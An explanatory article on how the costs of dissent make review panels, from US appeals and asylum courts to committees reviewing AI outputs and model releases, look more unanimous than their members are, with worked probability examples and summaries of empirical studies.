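# How the costs of dissent shape committees that review AI decisions

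## Why a panel can agree more than its members do

Organisations often give an important decision to a panel instead of one person, on the theory that several people will catch what one misses. Appeal courts, drug regulators and central banks work this way. Companies and public bodies now also use small panels to check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced, or to advise on whether a developer should release a new model. How much a panel catches depends partly on what its members lose by saying no.

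Suppose an AI system at a public agency drafts a letter refusing someone a benefit, and three reviewers must approve it. Approving takes one click, but a reviewer who objects has to write a memo, delay the letter for a few days and argue with a colleague who has already approved it. The third reviewer thinks the refusal is probably wrong, but she sees that the other two have approved it and approves it too. The agency then records a unanimous vote, with no mention of her doubt.

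### Disagreement, dissent and what dissent costs

The third reviewer disagreed but did not dissent. *Disagreement* here means a member's private view that the panel's decision is wrong, whether or not she voices it. *Dissent* means an openly recorded vote or opinion against the decision. The *cost of dissent* is what a member loses by dissenting rather than going along, in work, time, goodwill or career. The cost is *asymmetric* when one vote has a higher cost than the other, as the memo takes more work than the click. Ordinary software has this asymmetry too. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, a reviewer who requests changes must write some text, while one who approves need not, according to *ReviewAction*, a page of programmers' documentation on docs.rs. The rule is reasonable because the author needs to know what to fix, but it makes requesting changes more work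 than approving.

The vocabulary comes largely from research on judges. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, use *dissent aversion* for the tendency to vote with the majority despite disagreeing, because the costs of dissenting outweigh the benefits. One cost is the effort of writing a dissenting opinion. Another is the *collegiality cost*: the judge who wrote the majority opinion often has to revise it to answer the dissent, may resent the extra work and the criticism, and may be harder to win over in a later case. In their model, a judge's willingness to dissent, *d*, is the share of her disagreements with the majority that become dissents. If she disagrees with her two colleagues in 40% of cases and her *d* is 25%, she dissents in 10% of them. Someone who only counts votes sees the 10% and needs an estimate of *d* to work out the 40%.

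When a panel publishes no dissents, its rulings can hide large differences among its members. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court decides asylum appeals in panels of three and publishes no dissents. In *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025) studied 1,739 appeals from 2007, which software had assigned to judges more or less at random. Because each judge sat with many different colleagues, the researchers could use the joint decisions to estimate how each judge would have decided alone. They estimated that judges from the Social Democratic Party would have granted 20.3% of comparable appeals on average, about four times the 4.8% for judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

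The judge who chairs a Swiss panel also writes the first draft of its decision. By the same estimates, the chair could depart from the view of the panel's middle judge in about 45% of cases. Colleagues who want another result must spend time revising the draft, and Hangartner and colleagues count this effort as part of the cost of dissent. Their data do not show why the chair's colleagues gave way. They may have wanted to avoid the work or assumed that the chair knew the file better.

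### Persuasion, herding and cost

A member who starts out disagreeing may end up voting with the majority because a colleague persuaded her with a good reason, such as a page in the file that she had overlooked. Even if nobody gave her a reason, she may infer from two competent colleagues' approval that they know something she does not. Voting against one's own assessment on that basis is called *herding*. She may also still think the letter is wrong but vote with the majority to avoid writing the memo.

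Herding can be rational for each person who does it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain this with people who choose in turn, each holding one piece of private evidence that is more likely right than wrong. Ann goes first and follows her evidence. Bob can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own agrees, he chooses the same; if not, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob both approve. Carol reasons that Ann's evidence was favourable and Bob's probably was too. Together these outweigh her own evidence, so she approves whatever it shows. Everyone after Carol is in the same position, so even a fortieth approval adds no evidence beyond the first two.

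If people can see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices, the shared pool of evidence keeps growing and the group eventually settles on the right answer. The group can settle on the wrong answer and stay there if its members see only the choices. The US Food and Drug Administration changed how its advisers vote because it was worried about this kind of herding, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*.

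So of these routes, only persuasion reliably improves a decision, because it alone gives the member a new reason. Even then, colleagues must share their reasons honestly, and in a meeting they can just as easily share only their conclusions. Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016), in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, estimated whether judges in US criminal appeals make better decisions when they talk before voting. Talking reduced mistakes where judges tended to disagree at the outset or had poor information. It increased mistakes where like-minded judges had fairly good information, because some judges disregarded what they knew after hearing the others.

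These votes all look alike from outside. Psychologists have tried to separate herding from avoiding a social penalty by letting people answer in private, where disagreeing carries no such penalty. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reviews one such test by Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, he had people compare the lengths of lines after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer in 43% of trials when they spoke aloud and in 12.5% when they answered privately. People under no group pressure erred 1% of the time. On these figures, about 30 percentage points of the conformity came from having an audience, and about 11 came from treating the others' answers as evidence.

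Those proportions should not carry over unchanged to AI review. The lines had an obvious right answer, while reviewers of a difficult AI output are often unsure, which is when Sowden and colleagues note that people lean most on others' answers. Also, different people gave the public and private answers in Asch's test. The basic effect has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task with 210 participants and found errors in 33% of answers under group pressure. Paying for correct answers reduced that to 25%, so most of the effect remained.

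### What independence is worth

The case for using a panel rests on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, more often than any one member. If the second and third reviewers copy the first, the panel is right only 80% of the time, so the agency pays for two more reviewers without gaining accuracy.

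Even partial copying can remove most of the benefit of having a panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model in which each of the other members copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time on their own, and one leads while the other two each copy the leader half the time, the panel loses three quarters of its gain in accuracy over a single reviewer. The table shows this calculation and the other cases, including how Ann, Bob and Carol vote.

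| How three reviewers, each right 80% of the time, vote | Majority is right | Vote is unanimous | Unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on her own view | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Each forms her own view, then the odd one out goes along | 89.6% | 100% | 89.6% |
| In turn, herding like Ann, Bob and Carol | 84.8% | 84% | 85.7% |
| The later two copy the first half of the time | 82.4% | 72% | 90.0% |
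| The later two always copy the first | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

When only the odd one out keeps quiet, the decision doesn't change, since the other two would have outvoted her anyway. But among independent reviewers, a unanimous vote is right 98.5% of the time and a two-to-one vote only 80%, so an open split is a warning to look again. If the odd one out goes along with the majority, people who rely on the vote can't tell the safe cases from the doubtful ones.

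Silence does change the decision when it starts before a majority exists. Say the benefit letter is wrong and each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing. If everyone who notices objects, a majority stops the letter 89.6% of the time. If the reviewers are just as skilled but each one who notices objects only half the time, because the memo is a nuisance, a majority stops it 35.2% of the time.

Withheld dissent can also prevent discussion from correcting a wrong majority. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a team whose members each have a private answer and a public one. A member who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer with probability *c*. A small minority that is right can win the others over only if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*), where γ is the net rate at which visible dissent moves members towards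 the right answer and *a* is the chance that someone who went along comes to believe what she said. With the values in one of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.6, *a* = 0.5), the limit is about 55%. If *a* were zero, the limit would rise to 100%, so in this model silence traps a team in a wrong answer only if some members also come to believe the answer they went along with.

Researchers tested the idea on teams of AI language models. Forcing the models always to go along with the group nearly removed the benefit of discussion. Forbidding this increased the benefit for only one of the four models, the one whose public and private answers had differed. Applying these results to human reviewers is an inference, but they suggest that a rule requiring candour will do little for a panel whose members already say what they think.

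Condorcet's theorem applies to panels choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If members each have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows and approaches certainty. If that probability is below one half, adding members makes the majority less reliable. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, members who share evidence, methods or training will still tend to be wrong together. Three reviewers who all rely on the same AI-written summary of a case will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

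AI judges can make the same mistakes even when they don't see each other's answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models shared so many mistakes that the nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same skill would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, where independent judges would be expected to do so on less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that nine independent votes would justify.

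A panel that almost never splits therefore warrants checking. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, propose comparing how often advisers disagree with the rate expected if they were independent. By their formula, three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time should split in 48% of cases. A much lower figure may just mean that the cases are easy or that some reviewers are far better than others. If a gap remains after allowing for that, the members are probably not judging independently. The proposal rests on theory and simulation so far, and a gap would not show whether the cause was copying, shared blind spots or having to write a memo to dissent.

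### Two kinds of AI review, and why the evidence starts in court

Panels do two different jobs with AI. In *output review*, they check individual things that a system has produced, such as a letter, a code change or a decision to remove a post. The cases are numerous and fairly similar, the same colleagues meet repeatedly, and each objection takes a little time and uses up a little goodwill. In *release approval*, a *release committee*, a body inside or beside an AI developer, decides whether the developer may deploy a model, or makes a recommendation. These decisions are rarer and larger, the evidence is incomplete, and an objection may delay a product that much of the company has been working on. Release approval is more like a drug committee's vote on a new medicine than a judge's vote on an appeal.

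Courts nonetheless provide the best measurements. Many assign judges to cases randomly or nearly randomly, so a judge who dissents more than her colleagues has not simply drawn harder cases. Courts also often record each judge's vote, and they decide many cases. The database that Iaryczower and colleagues used covers roughly 16,000 from the US federal courts of appeals. With that much data, researchers can estimate disagreement as well as count dissents, and Fischman (2007) found in *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus* that the dissent rate substantially understates disagreement.

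Applying such results to AI panels is an inference, and the two settings differ in at least one way that probably matters. US federal judges hold their posts for life, so a dissent costs them effort and goodwill but not their jobs. A reviewer employed by the company whose model she is assessing has no such protection, so dissent may well cost her more than the court studies could detect.

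## US federal courts of appeals: caseload, court size and dissent

Someone who loses a case in a US federal trial court can usually appeal to one of twelve regional courts of appeals, known as circuits. The smallest has six judgeships and the largest 29. A panel of three judges, drawn more or less at random from the circuit, hears an ordinary appeal. They read the written arguments, listen to the lawyers in some cases, confer, and decide by majority. One judge in the majority writes the court's opinion, and if the court publishes it, later panels in that circuit generally have to follow it. A judge who disagrees can sign the opinion anyway or write a dissent. The Supreme Court takes very few of these cases, so the panel's decision is usually final.

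Judges must write their share of majority opinions, which averaged 54 per active judge in 2008, but dissents are optional. Epstein and colleagues therefore treat a dissent as extra work that a judge takes on only if she expects its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

### The model and a worked example

The costs of dissent are the hours spent writing and the ill will of a colleague who has to revise the majority opinion in reply (the collegiality cost). But a dissent may influence later law, improve the judge's reputation or persuade the Supreme Court to take the case. Some judges also enjoy expressing their views.

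A heavier caseload should lower the willingness to dissent, *d*, because judges have less time to spare for a dissent and busy colleagues will resent the extra work more. A larger court should raise *d*, because any two of its judges sit together less often, so a grudge between them does less damage. In the model, every judge on a court has the same *d*, whereas research on asylum panels estimates separate costs of dissent for the minority and the majority.

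To see how much disagreement a low dissent rate can hide, suppose a court has 12 judges, five appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic ones. The Republican appointees privately favour the conservative side in 70% of cases and the Democratic appointees in 30%, so the two groups disagree in 40%. A judge dissents only when she sits with two appointees of the other party, and then in only a quarter of the cases where she disagrees with them (*d* = 25%).

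A Republican appointee has 11 possible colleagues, seven of them Democratic appointees. She sits with two Democratic appointees in 7/11 × 6/10, or 38%, of her cases. She disagrees with them in 40% of these cases and dissents in a quarter of the disagreements, so she dissents in 0.38 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 3.8%, of her cases. A Democratic appointee is outnumbered less often (5/11 × 4/10, or 18% of the time) and dissents in 1.8% of her cases. Averaged over the 12 judges, 2.6% of votes are dissents. Each case has three votes, so 7.8 cases in 100 have a dissent, although one judge disagrees with the other two in nearly a third of all cases.

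If the two groups disagreed in 20% of cases and dissented in half of their disagreements, the dissent rate would be the same. The rate also depends on who sits on the court. A court with ten appointees of one party and two of the other would have a dissent in 4.5% of cases, while a court with six of each would have one in 8.2%, even if the judges on both were equally candid.

Reluctance to dissent also makes judges' votes a misleading record of their views. In the ten-to-two court, a Democratic appointee who never dissented would vote for the conservative side in 63% of cases despite favouring it in only 30%, so her votes would make her look like a moderate conservative.

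The arithmetic leaves out bargaining, in which a judge who feels strongly threatens to dissent and a colleague who cares less may give way to avoid the trouble. Beim and Kastellec found this kind of influence in death penalty appeals, where the potential for dissent significantly influenced panels' decisions. They conclude that counting actual dissents greatly understates the importance of the right to dissent. When no dissent is filed, the minority judge may have kept quiet, or she may have got some of what she wanted.

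### What a dissent costs and what it brings

To measure the extra work for the majority, Epstein and colleagues took a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, 80 of them with dissents. Majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was not, a difference of 41%. Allowing for the circuit, its caseload, the type of case, whether the panel reversed the lower court and whether it was hearing the case for the first time barely changed the gap, which came to about 1,380 words. (In their introduction they put the increase at about 20%, which matches neither calculation.)

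Some of those words probably have nothing to do with the dissent. Hard cases need longer opinions and also divide judges, and the controls for difficulty are crude. In their sample of 446 Supreme Court cases, the researchers could also control for a case's importance, measured by later citations. Among the argued cases, a single dissent was associated with about 1,000 extra words if the majority opinion mentioned it. If the majority ignored it, the difference was under 300 words and could have been chance. This is what one would expect if judges writing for the majority spend time answering dissents.

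The measured benefits of dissent are small. Over roughly two decades, judges in the same circuit never cited 72 of the 80 dissents, and judges in other circuits never cited 75. The majority opinions in these cases averaged about 13 citations within the circuit. Eighty dissents is a small sample, and *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), a later book by the same researchers, drew on another 422 from a second database.

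A dissent may do more to persuade the Supreme Court to hear a case. Among petitions from 1986 to 1993, the Court agreed to hear only 9.0% of cases with a dissent in the court of appeals, but that was well above the 1.7% for cases without one. The comparison doesn't control for other features of a case, such as a conflict between circuits, that might make both a dissent and Supreme Court review more likely. Epstein and colleagues note that studies with more controls also find an effect.

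Douglas Ginsburg, a long-serving judge on the District of Columbia (D.C.) Circuit, describes judges making this calculation in the panel's private conference (Ginsburg 2013, *The Behavior of Federal Judges: A View from the D.C. Circuit*). Sometimes a judge says that his colleagues have not convinced him but that he won't dissent, because the issue matters little to the development of the law. At other times a judge waits to see whether the opinion is written in a way he can sign.

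Supreme Court justices each write only eight to ten majority opinions a year, and 62% of the Court's cases have a dissent, against about 8% of published appeals court decisions. Part of the gap comes from having nine judges instead of three. If each of *n* judges independently favours the appellant with probability *p*, and a split leads to a dissent with probability *d*, the chance of at least one dissent is *d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 25%, this gives 15.8% for three judges and 24.0% for nine. That is an increase of about half, whereas the Supreme Court's actual rate is seven or eight times that of the appeals courts. Epstein and colleagues take the rest of the gap as strong evidence that appeals judges are more averse to dissent. That is plausible, but the justices also choose their own cases and mostly choose hard ones, so some of the rest must come from more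 frequent disagreement.

### Busier courts and larger courts

The main test of the two predictions covers the 12 circuits from 1990 to 2006, or 204 circuit-years. For each circuit-year, Epstein and colleagues divided the number of dissents by the number of cases the court had decided on their merits. They then related this rate to cases per judge, the number of judges and the spread of the judges' political views.

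The dissent rate averaged 2.8% of cases, ranging from 1.1% in the Eleventh Circuit to 4.8% in the Sixth. A circuit with 10% more cases per judge had about 7% fewer dissents per case, while one with 10% more judges had about 6.5% more. These changes are relative, so 7% fewer dissents means a fall from 2.8% of cases to about 2.6%. A wider political spread also went with more dissent. The regression controls for year-to-year changes common to all circuits, but not for lasting differences between them, such as a local tradition of avoiding dissent.

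The Fifth Circuit's split in the early 1980s offers a possible test of whether court size affects dissent. The court had 25 judges before the split; afterwards, the new Fifth had 13 and the new Eleventh had 12. Judges on smaller courts should be closer colleagues and dissent less often, and the Fifth's dissent rate did fall, from an average of 3.6% in 1971–1982 to 1.7% in 1983–2007. The Eleventh also averaged 1.7%.

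After a closer look, Epstein and colleagues concluded that court size was the wrong explanation. Ten of the 25 judges had joined only in 1980, so for most of the earlier period the court had about 15 judges, hardly more than the 13 it had later. The caseload per judge, however, had changed a great deal. In a regression that included both, caseload had a strong negative relation to dissent (50 more cases per judge went with a dissent rate about one percentage point lower), and the number of judges had none. The episode therefore supports their prediction about caseload but not the one about court size. The evidence comes from one court over 37 years, though, and a lot besides the caseload changed in that time.

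### How much of the caseload effect is real

A problem with comparing these figures is that the dissent rate (dissents divided by cases) and the caseload (cases divided by judges) both depend on the number of decided cases. Anything that raises that number without adding dissents will lower the dissent rate and raise the caseload.

A court's dissent rate can fall as its caseload grows even if each judge dissents as many times as before. Suppose ten judges decide 1,000 cases in a year, 30 of them with a dissent. The next year they decide 1,000 similar cases, again with a dissent in 30, and another 1,000 so simple that the judges agree on every one. Cases per judge double from 100 to 200 and the dissent rate halves from 3% to 1.5%, although the heavier workload hasn't deterred any dissents.

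Judges with 10% more cases had an estimated 7% fewer dissents per case, though each wrote nearly 3% more dissents in total. The 7% difference is much closer to the roughly 9% expected if each judge wrote a fixed number of dissents than to the zero expected if dissents kept pace with cases. The judges may have lacked time to dissent more often, as the model predicts, or the extra cases may have given them little to disagree about. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight cases by difficulty. The same problem affects the Fifth Circuit regression and their finding that a 10% fall in the Supreme Court's argued cases went with a 3.3% rise in dissenting opinions per case.

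The D.C. Circuit shows why case difficulty matters. It had the lightest caseload in 1990, about 67 cases per judge against an average of 130, and the second-highest dissent rate over 1990–2007, at 4.6%. The model predicts this combination, but the size of the court's cases could also help explain it. About a third are challenges to federal agencies, with records that can run to thousands of pages, and Ginsburg estimates that these make up at least two-thirds of the court's work. Cases this large are part of the reason its judges hear so few, and they also give the judges a lot to disagree about.

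Lindquist (2007), in *Bureaucratization and Balkanization*, left out the D.C. Circuit for this reason and studied the other 11 circuits from 1983 to 2005. She found no significant relation between cases per judge and the dissent rate after controlling for how often each court heard oral argument and for its share of criminal and prisoner appeals, which tend to be easier. If a court's caseload doubled from 100 to 200 cases per judge, the later estimate by Epstein and colleagues would imply a fall in the dissent rate from, say, 2.8% to 1.7%. Lindquist's estimate implies a fall of about 0.1 percentage points, and of less than 1 point even at the edge of her margin of error.

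Her figure may be somewhat too low because she held oral argument constant, which removed any effect of caseload that works through it. She found that busy courts hear fewer oral arguments, and that those that hear fewer have fewer dissents. But this can't explain much of the gap, since a drop of ten percentage points in the oral argument rate went with a drop of only 0.2 points in the dissent rate. The two studies also cover different years, so leaving out the D.C. Circuit may not be the whole explanation.

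#### A sudden flood of immigration cases

A better test would increase judges' workload for reasons unrelated to the cases in which dissents are counted. Something close to this happened in 2002, when the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' rulings, cleared its backlog by issuing thousands of summary denials. Many of the people affected lived in New York and California, so their appeals went to the Second and Ninth Circuits. Between 2001 and 2005, annual appeals from administrative bodies rose from 237 to 2,784 in the Second Circuit and from 1,054 to 6,870 in the Ninth.

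*Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* (Lavie, 2016) examines how the surge in immigration appeals affected unrelated civil appeals. Ninth Circuit judges dissented less in the civil cases, though the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, in a post with the same title as the paper, describes the decrease as slight. The Second Circuit instead reversed fewer lower-court decisions and took longer to decide. Lavie attributes the difference to the two courts' habits, as the Second Circuit held more firmly to procedures such as oral argument than the Ninth did.

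In *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (2017), Newman, a judge on the Second Circuit, objected that the number of cases reaching panels on his court had risen by only 16%, while filings had risen by 66%. He attributed the 1.3-percentage-point fall in reversals to ordinary variation in the mix of cases. Newman was defending his own court, but his count suggests that the surge was a milder test of the effects of caseload than the filings imply. He did not count panel cases for the Ninth Circuit, where dissents fell.

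Two further studies look at reversals, which give some evidence of whether busy judges simply accept the decision under review. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) found that the same surge lowered reversals in unrelated civil appeals. *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell 2026) reproduced the result with Huang's data but not with a public database of opinions. It also tested whether adding judges raises reversals, by comparing 24 state appeals courts, some of which gained judges when legislatures expanded them. Each new judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.3, so the result is consistent with either a useful effect or none.

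#### Courts outside the United States

Researchers can make a more direct comparison at the Czech Constitutional Court, where they can look at how busy each judge was when a case came up. Paulík and Vartazaryan (2024), in *Disagreement on a Bench*, found that judges there were less likely to write separately when their own workload was high. They count dissents together with concurrences, which accept the result but add to or change the reasons. Their method avoids dividing a court's yearly dissents by its yearly cases, and their finding fits the idea that judges ration their time. However, they also report that Songer, Szmer and Johnson (2011) found no relation between workload and dissent at the Supreme Court of Canada.

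A heavy workload probably suppresses some dissent. The Czech result and the small drop in the Ninth Circuit both support this, and neither depends on the shared case count. The effect seems to vary from court to court. A 7% fall in dissent for every 10% rise in workload is best treated as an upper estimate, because an unknown part of it comes from the shared case count and from easy cases.

By inference, a change in the mix of work can lower the objection rate on panels that review AI outputs. If an agency's queue doubles because its system starts drafting thousands of routine letters, the share of letters with an objection will fall even if reviewers are as frank as before. A manager who wants to know whether the workload is discouraging objections should compare objection rates for the same kind of letter before and after the increase. She could also add routine work to some reviewers'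 queues but not others', and compare how often the two groups object to identical test letters.

### Does a small court discourage dissent?

The evidence that judges in small courts dissent less to protect their relationships is weaker still. Lindquist found slightly more dissent in larger circuits, but ten additional judges were associated with a dissent rate only 0.29 percentage points higher, and the result was on the edge of statistical significance. Political differences mattered far more in her data, with a rise of 2.5 points from the least to the most politically divided circuit.

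The D.C. Circuit again fits the pattern poorly. It usually has about ten judges, who work in one building and sit together constantly, which should discourage dissent. Ginsburg thought of it as a friendly court and was surprised to learn how high its dissent rate was. Two judges, who filed 20% of its dissents between 1990 and 2007, were part of the reason. The rate averaged 5.5% in the first eight years and 3.6% in the next ten, by which time both had left or were about to leave. Without them, the rate in the first period would have been 3.9%, so they accounted for most of the decline. One or two members of a small group can set its dissent rate, so the rate is a poor guide to how strongly the other members are discouraged from dissenting.

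Paulík and Vartazaryan tested the idea another way. Czech constitutional judges sit in chambers of three, and since 2016 the membership has changed every two years. If a judge holds back to stay on good terms with her chamber, she should dissent more readily as the next change approaches, because she will soon be working with other people. They found no sign that judges considered how dissent would affect their relations with colleagues. None of this shows that goodwill is unimportant, since the number of judges is only a rough proxy for how often two of them meet. Other researchers have measured how often they meet directly.

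### When dissent brings more than it used to

These studies all look for changes in the cost of dissent, but the benefit can change too, and in the US it seems to have done so. In *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, Larsen and Devins (2026) begin with the puzzle that separate opinions in the appeals courts are on the rise even though writing them is still extra work, which they compare to asking for more homework. The model of Epstein and colleagues makes this rise more puzzling. Larsen and Devins drew on interviews with more than 25 federal appeals judges, at least one from every circuit, appointed by presidents from Gerald Ford to Joe Biden.

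A separate opinion still delays the case, burdens the majority opinion's author and takes time from other appeals, some of which will then get no oral argument and no published opinion. Panels still try to avoid dissents. In some circuits, after a two-to-one vote, the majority asks the third judge whether a narrower ruling would let her join. Judges also described leaving an opinion unpublished to appease an unhappy colleague. Some of what Epstein and colleagues would count as agreement is therefore negotiated.

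Appeals judges used to write dissents and other separate opinions mainly for their colleagues and the parties. Some now write for a national political audience, and their colleagues complain that they "write for Twitter". Larsen and Devins suggest that a few may be auditioning for the Supreme Court or campaigning for a cause. In 2025, one Ninth Circuit judge released an 18-minute video with his dissent in a gun case. It showed him taking firearms apart in his chambers. Epstein and colleagues used later citations as their measure, which would miss most of what a judge gains from that kind of attention.

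Interviews can show that judges see this happening, but not how much of the increase it explains. Larsen and Devins also point to growing political division among judges, which would produce more dissent even if nobody outside the court were reading. Their interviews also suggest that good relations don't always discourage dissent. Judges said they are more willing to dissent on a friendly court because they know they will still be friends afterwards.

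By analogy, a member of an AI release committee might object more often if objecting won her a reputation outside the company, even if she had found nothing more to object to. Removing the extra work of dissent gives her no new reason to object to a release she thinks is fine, but offering her attention does. Larsen and Devins want to keep dissents that are part of a panel's own deliberation and discourage those that play to an outside audience. They would abolish opinions in which judges protest the full court's refusal to rehear a case. By the time judges write these, the case is over and nobody on the court is left to persuade.

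## Asylum panels in the Ninth Circuit: estimating hidden disagreement

Researchers can compare how the same judge votes with different colleagues to distinguish agreement from unspoken disagreement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, uses a computer to assign asylum appeals to its panels at random, so over several years each judge hears a similar mix of cases with a changing set of colleagues. If a judge votes for asylum more often when her colleagues tend to favour it, the strength of the cases can't be the reason.

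Fischman and Law (2009), in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?*, counted the votes in 1,892 Ninth Circuit asylum appeals. Republican appointees voted for asylum in 6% of cases when both colleagues were Republican appointees, 12% when one was a Democratic appointee and 20% when both were. The corresponding rates for Democratic appointees were 15%, 25% and 35%. A Republican appointee with two Democratic colleagues was therefore more likely to vote for asylum than a Democratic appointee with two Republican colleagues. These differences rarely appeared as dissents, because the panels decided 95% of the appeals unanimously.

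In his 2007 working paper, Fischman used the same appeals to estimate how often the judges privately disagreed. (He dates the cases to 1992 through 2000, while the later article says 1992 to 2001.) His method depends on a model of how private views turn into votes.

### A position, a cutoff and two costs

The model puts the judges on a line, with higher numbers for those more sympathetic to asylum seekers. Each case has a cutoff on the same line, lower for stronger claims. A judge privately favours asylum if she is above the cutoff and refusal if she is below it. Her distance from the cutoff measures how strongly she holds that view and equals what she loses by voting against it.

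A split vote costs the dissenter *c_d* and each judge in the majority *c_m*. The majority's cost includes the greater chance that a higher court will overturn a divided decision. The judges vote one at a time, in random order, and can't change their votes. Each chooses the vote that costs her least, given how the others will respond.

For the asylum cases, Fischman estimated *c_d* at 1.71 and *c_m* at 1.36. In a case with its cutoff at 0, a judge at −1.0, who favours refusal, might sit with colleagues at 0.5 and 2.0, who favour asylum. Dissenting would cost her 1.71, while going along would cost her 1.0. She can't get a unanimous refusal, because the colleague at 2.0 would rather dissent than join her. She therefore votes with her colleagues, and the panel unanimously grants asylum.

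In another case, a judge at −2.0 sits with colleagues at 0.5 and 1.0. Voting with them to grant asylum would cost her 2.0, so she would rather dissent, and they know it. Her dissent would cost each of them 1.36, while voting with her to refuse asylum costs them only 0.5 and 1.0. Both therefore vote with her, and the panel unanimously refuses asylum although two of its three members wanted to grant it.

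The table gives these two results and four others, all with the cutoff at 0.

| Judge who favours refusal | Colleagues who favour asylum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.5 and 2.0 | Unanimous for asylum |
| −2.0 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Unanimous for refusal |
| −2.0 | 0.5 and 2.0 | Two to one for asylum, with a dissent |
| −1.0 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Unanimous; for refusal one time in three |
| −1.0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | Unanimous; for refusal one time in six |
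| −2.0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | Half the time unanimous for refusal, half the time two to one for asylum |

A dissent is certain only when judges on both sides feel too strongly to give way, or when neither judge in the majority minds a dissent enough to avoid it. With judges at −2.0, 0.5 and 2.0, the middle judge would change her vote to avoid a dissent, but one of the others will dissent whatever she does, so she votes as she thinks. When no judge feels strongly, as with judges at −1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the first to vote decides the outcome because the others would rather follow her than split the panel.

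The cost to the majority, *c_m*, determines whether reluctance to dissent changes decisions or only hides disagreement. If *c_m* were zero, the majority would win every case in the model, and a high *c_d* would only make the result look unanimous. If *c_m* is above zero, a judge who is willing to dissent can change the result, and when she does, no dissent is recorded.

Making dissent easier can therefore change a panel's decisions without adding to the number of dissents on file. Suppose a judge at −1.5 sits with colleagues at 0.5 and 1.0. At a *c_d* of 1.71, she isn't willing to dissent, and she gets her way only when she votes first. If *c_d* fell to 1.40, she would be willing to dissent, and her colleagues would give way every time. No one would dissent in either case. The same could be true of panels that review AI, though this is an inference.

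### What the asylum votes imply

Fischman could not observe the judges' positions or the cutoff in each case, so he estimated the positions and costs that made the actual votes most probable. He estimated a separate position for each of the 65 judges who had heard at least ten of the appeals. The model lets a judge's view vary from case to case around her usual position, and the size of that variation is the unit of the scale. He then simulated many possible sets of private views for every case, kept those that would have produced the recorded votes, and counted how often the judges privately agreed in those sets.

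The three judges initially agreed in an estimated 48.9% of cases. In 32.5%, one judge gave way to the other two, and in 13.3%, two gave way to one. The remaining 5.3% had a dissent. So in about half the cases, one judge initially disagreed with her two colleagues, and she dissented in roughly 10% of those, which is the estimate of the willingness to dissent, *d*. The estimate of initial agreement has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, so the votes are compatible with anything from about 38% to 60%.

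By these figures, about 20% of votes also changed. Of the 300 votes in 100 cases, one changed in each of 32.5 cases and two in each of 13.3, for a total of about 59. When the judges compromised, they settled on the minority's view in 13.3 of 45.8 cases, a little under a third. On these estimates, a lone judge got the result she wanted about two and a half times as often as she dissented.

The median Democratic appointee is only 0.85 above the median Republican appointee, a gap half the size of the cost of dissent. Individual judges differ far more, and the appointing president's party poorly predicts some judges' views. Judge Noonan, a Reagan appointee, would have favoured asylum in an estimated 61% of cases, compared with 2% for Judge Farris, a Carter appointee.

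So much agreement needs explaining because some judges had very different voting records. Judge Reinhardt voted for asylum in 62% of his cases and Judge Wallace in 4% of his. If each had voted as he thought, they would have disagreed in at least 58% of any large set of cases they heard together. Fischman corrected for their colleagues' influence and estimated that Reinhardt privately favoured asylum in 92% of cases and Wallace in 1%.

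### Sex discrimination cases

Fischman ran the same analysis on 977 sex discrimination and sexual harassment cases from other circuits between 1995 and 2002. The decisions were also mostly unanimous (93%), but the judges had agreed from the start in only an estimated 57% of cases. The dissenter's cost was 3.21, slightly more than the 2.98 gap between the median Democratic and Republican appointees, so lone judges often gave way. The majority's cost was zero, which implies that majorities did not give way to lone judges.

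The working paper contradicts itself. It puts the share of compromises that ended on the minority's side at roughly a third in both sets of cases, but in the model a majority never gives way when *c_m* is zero, so the claim can hold only for asylum.

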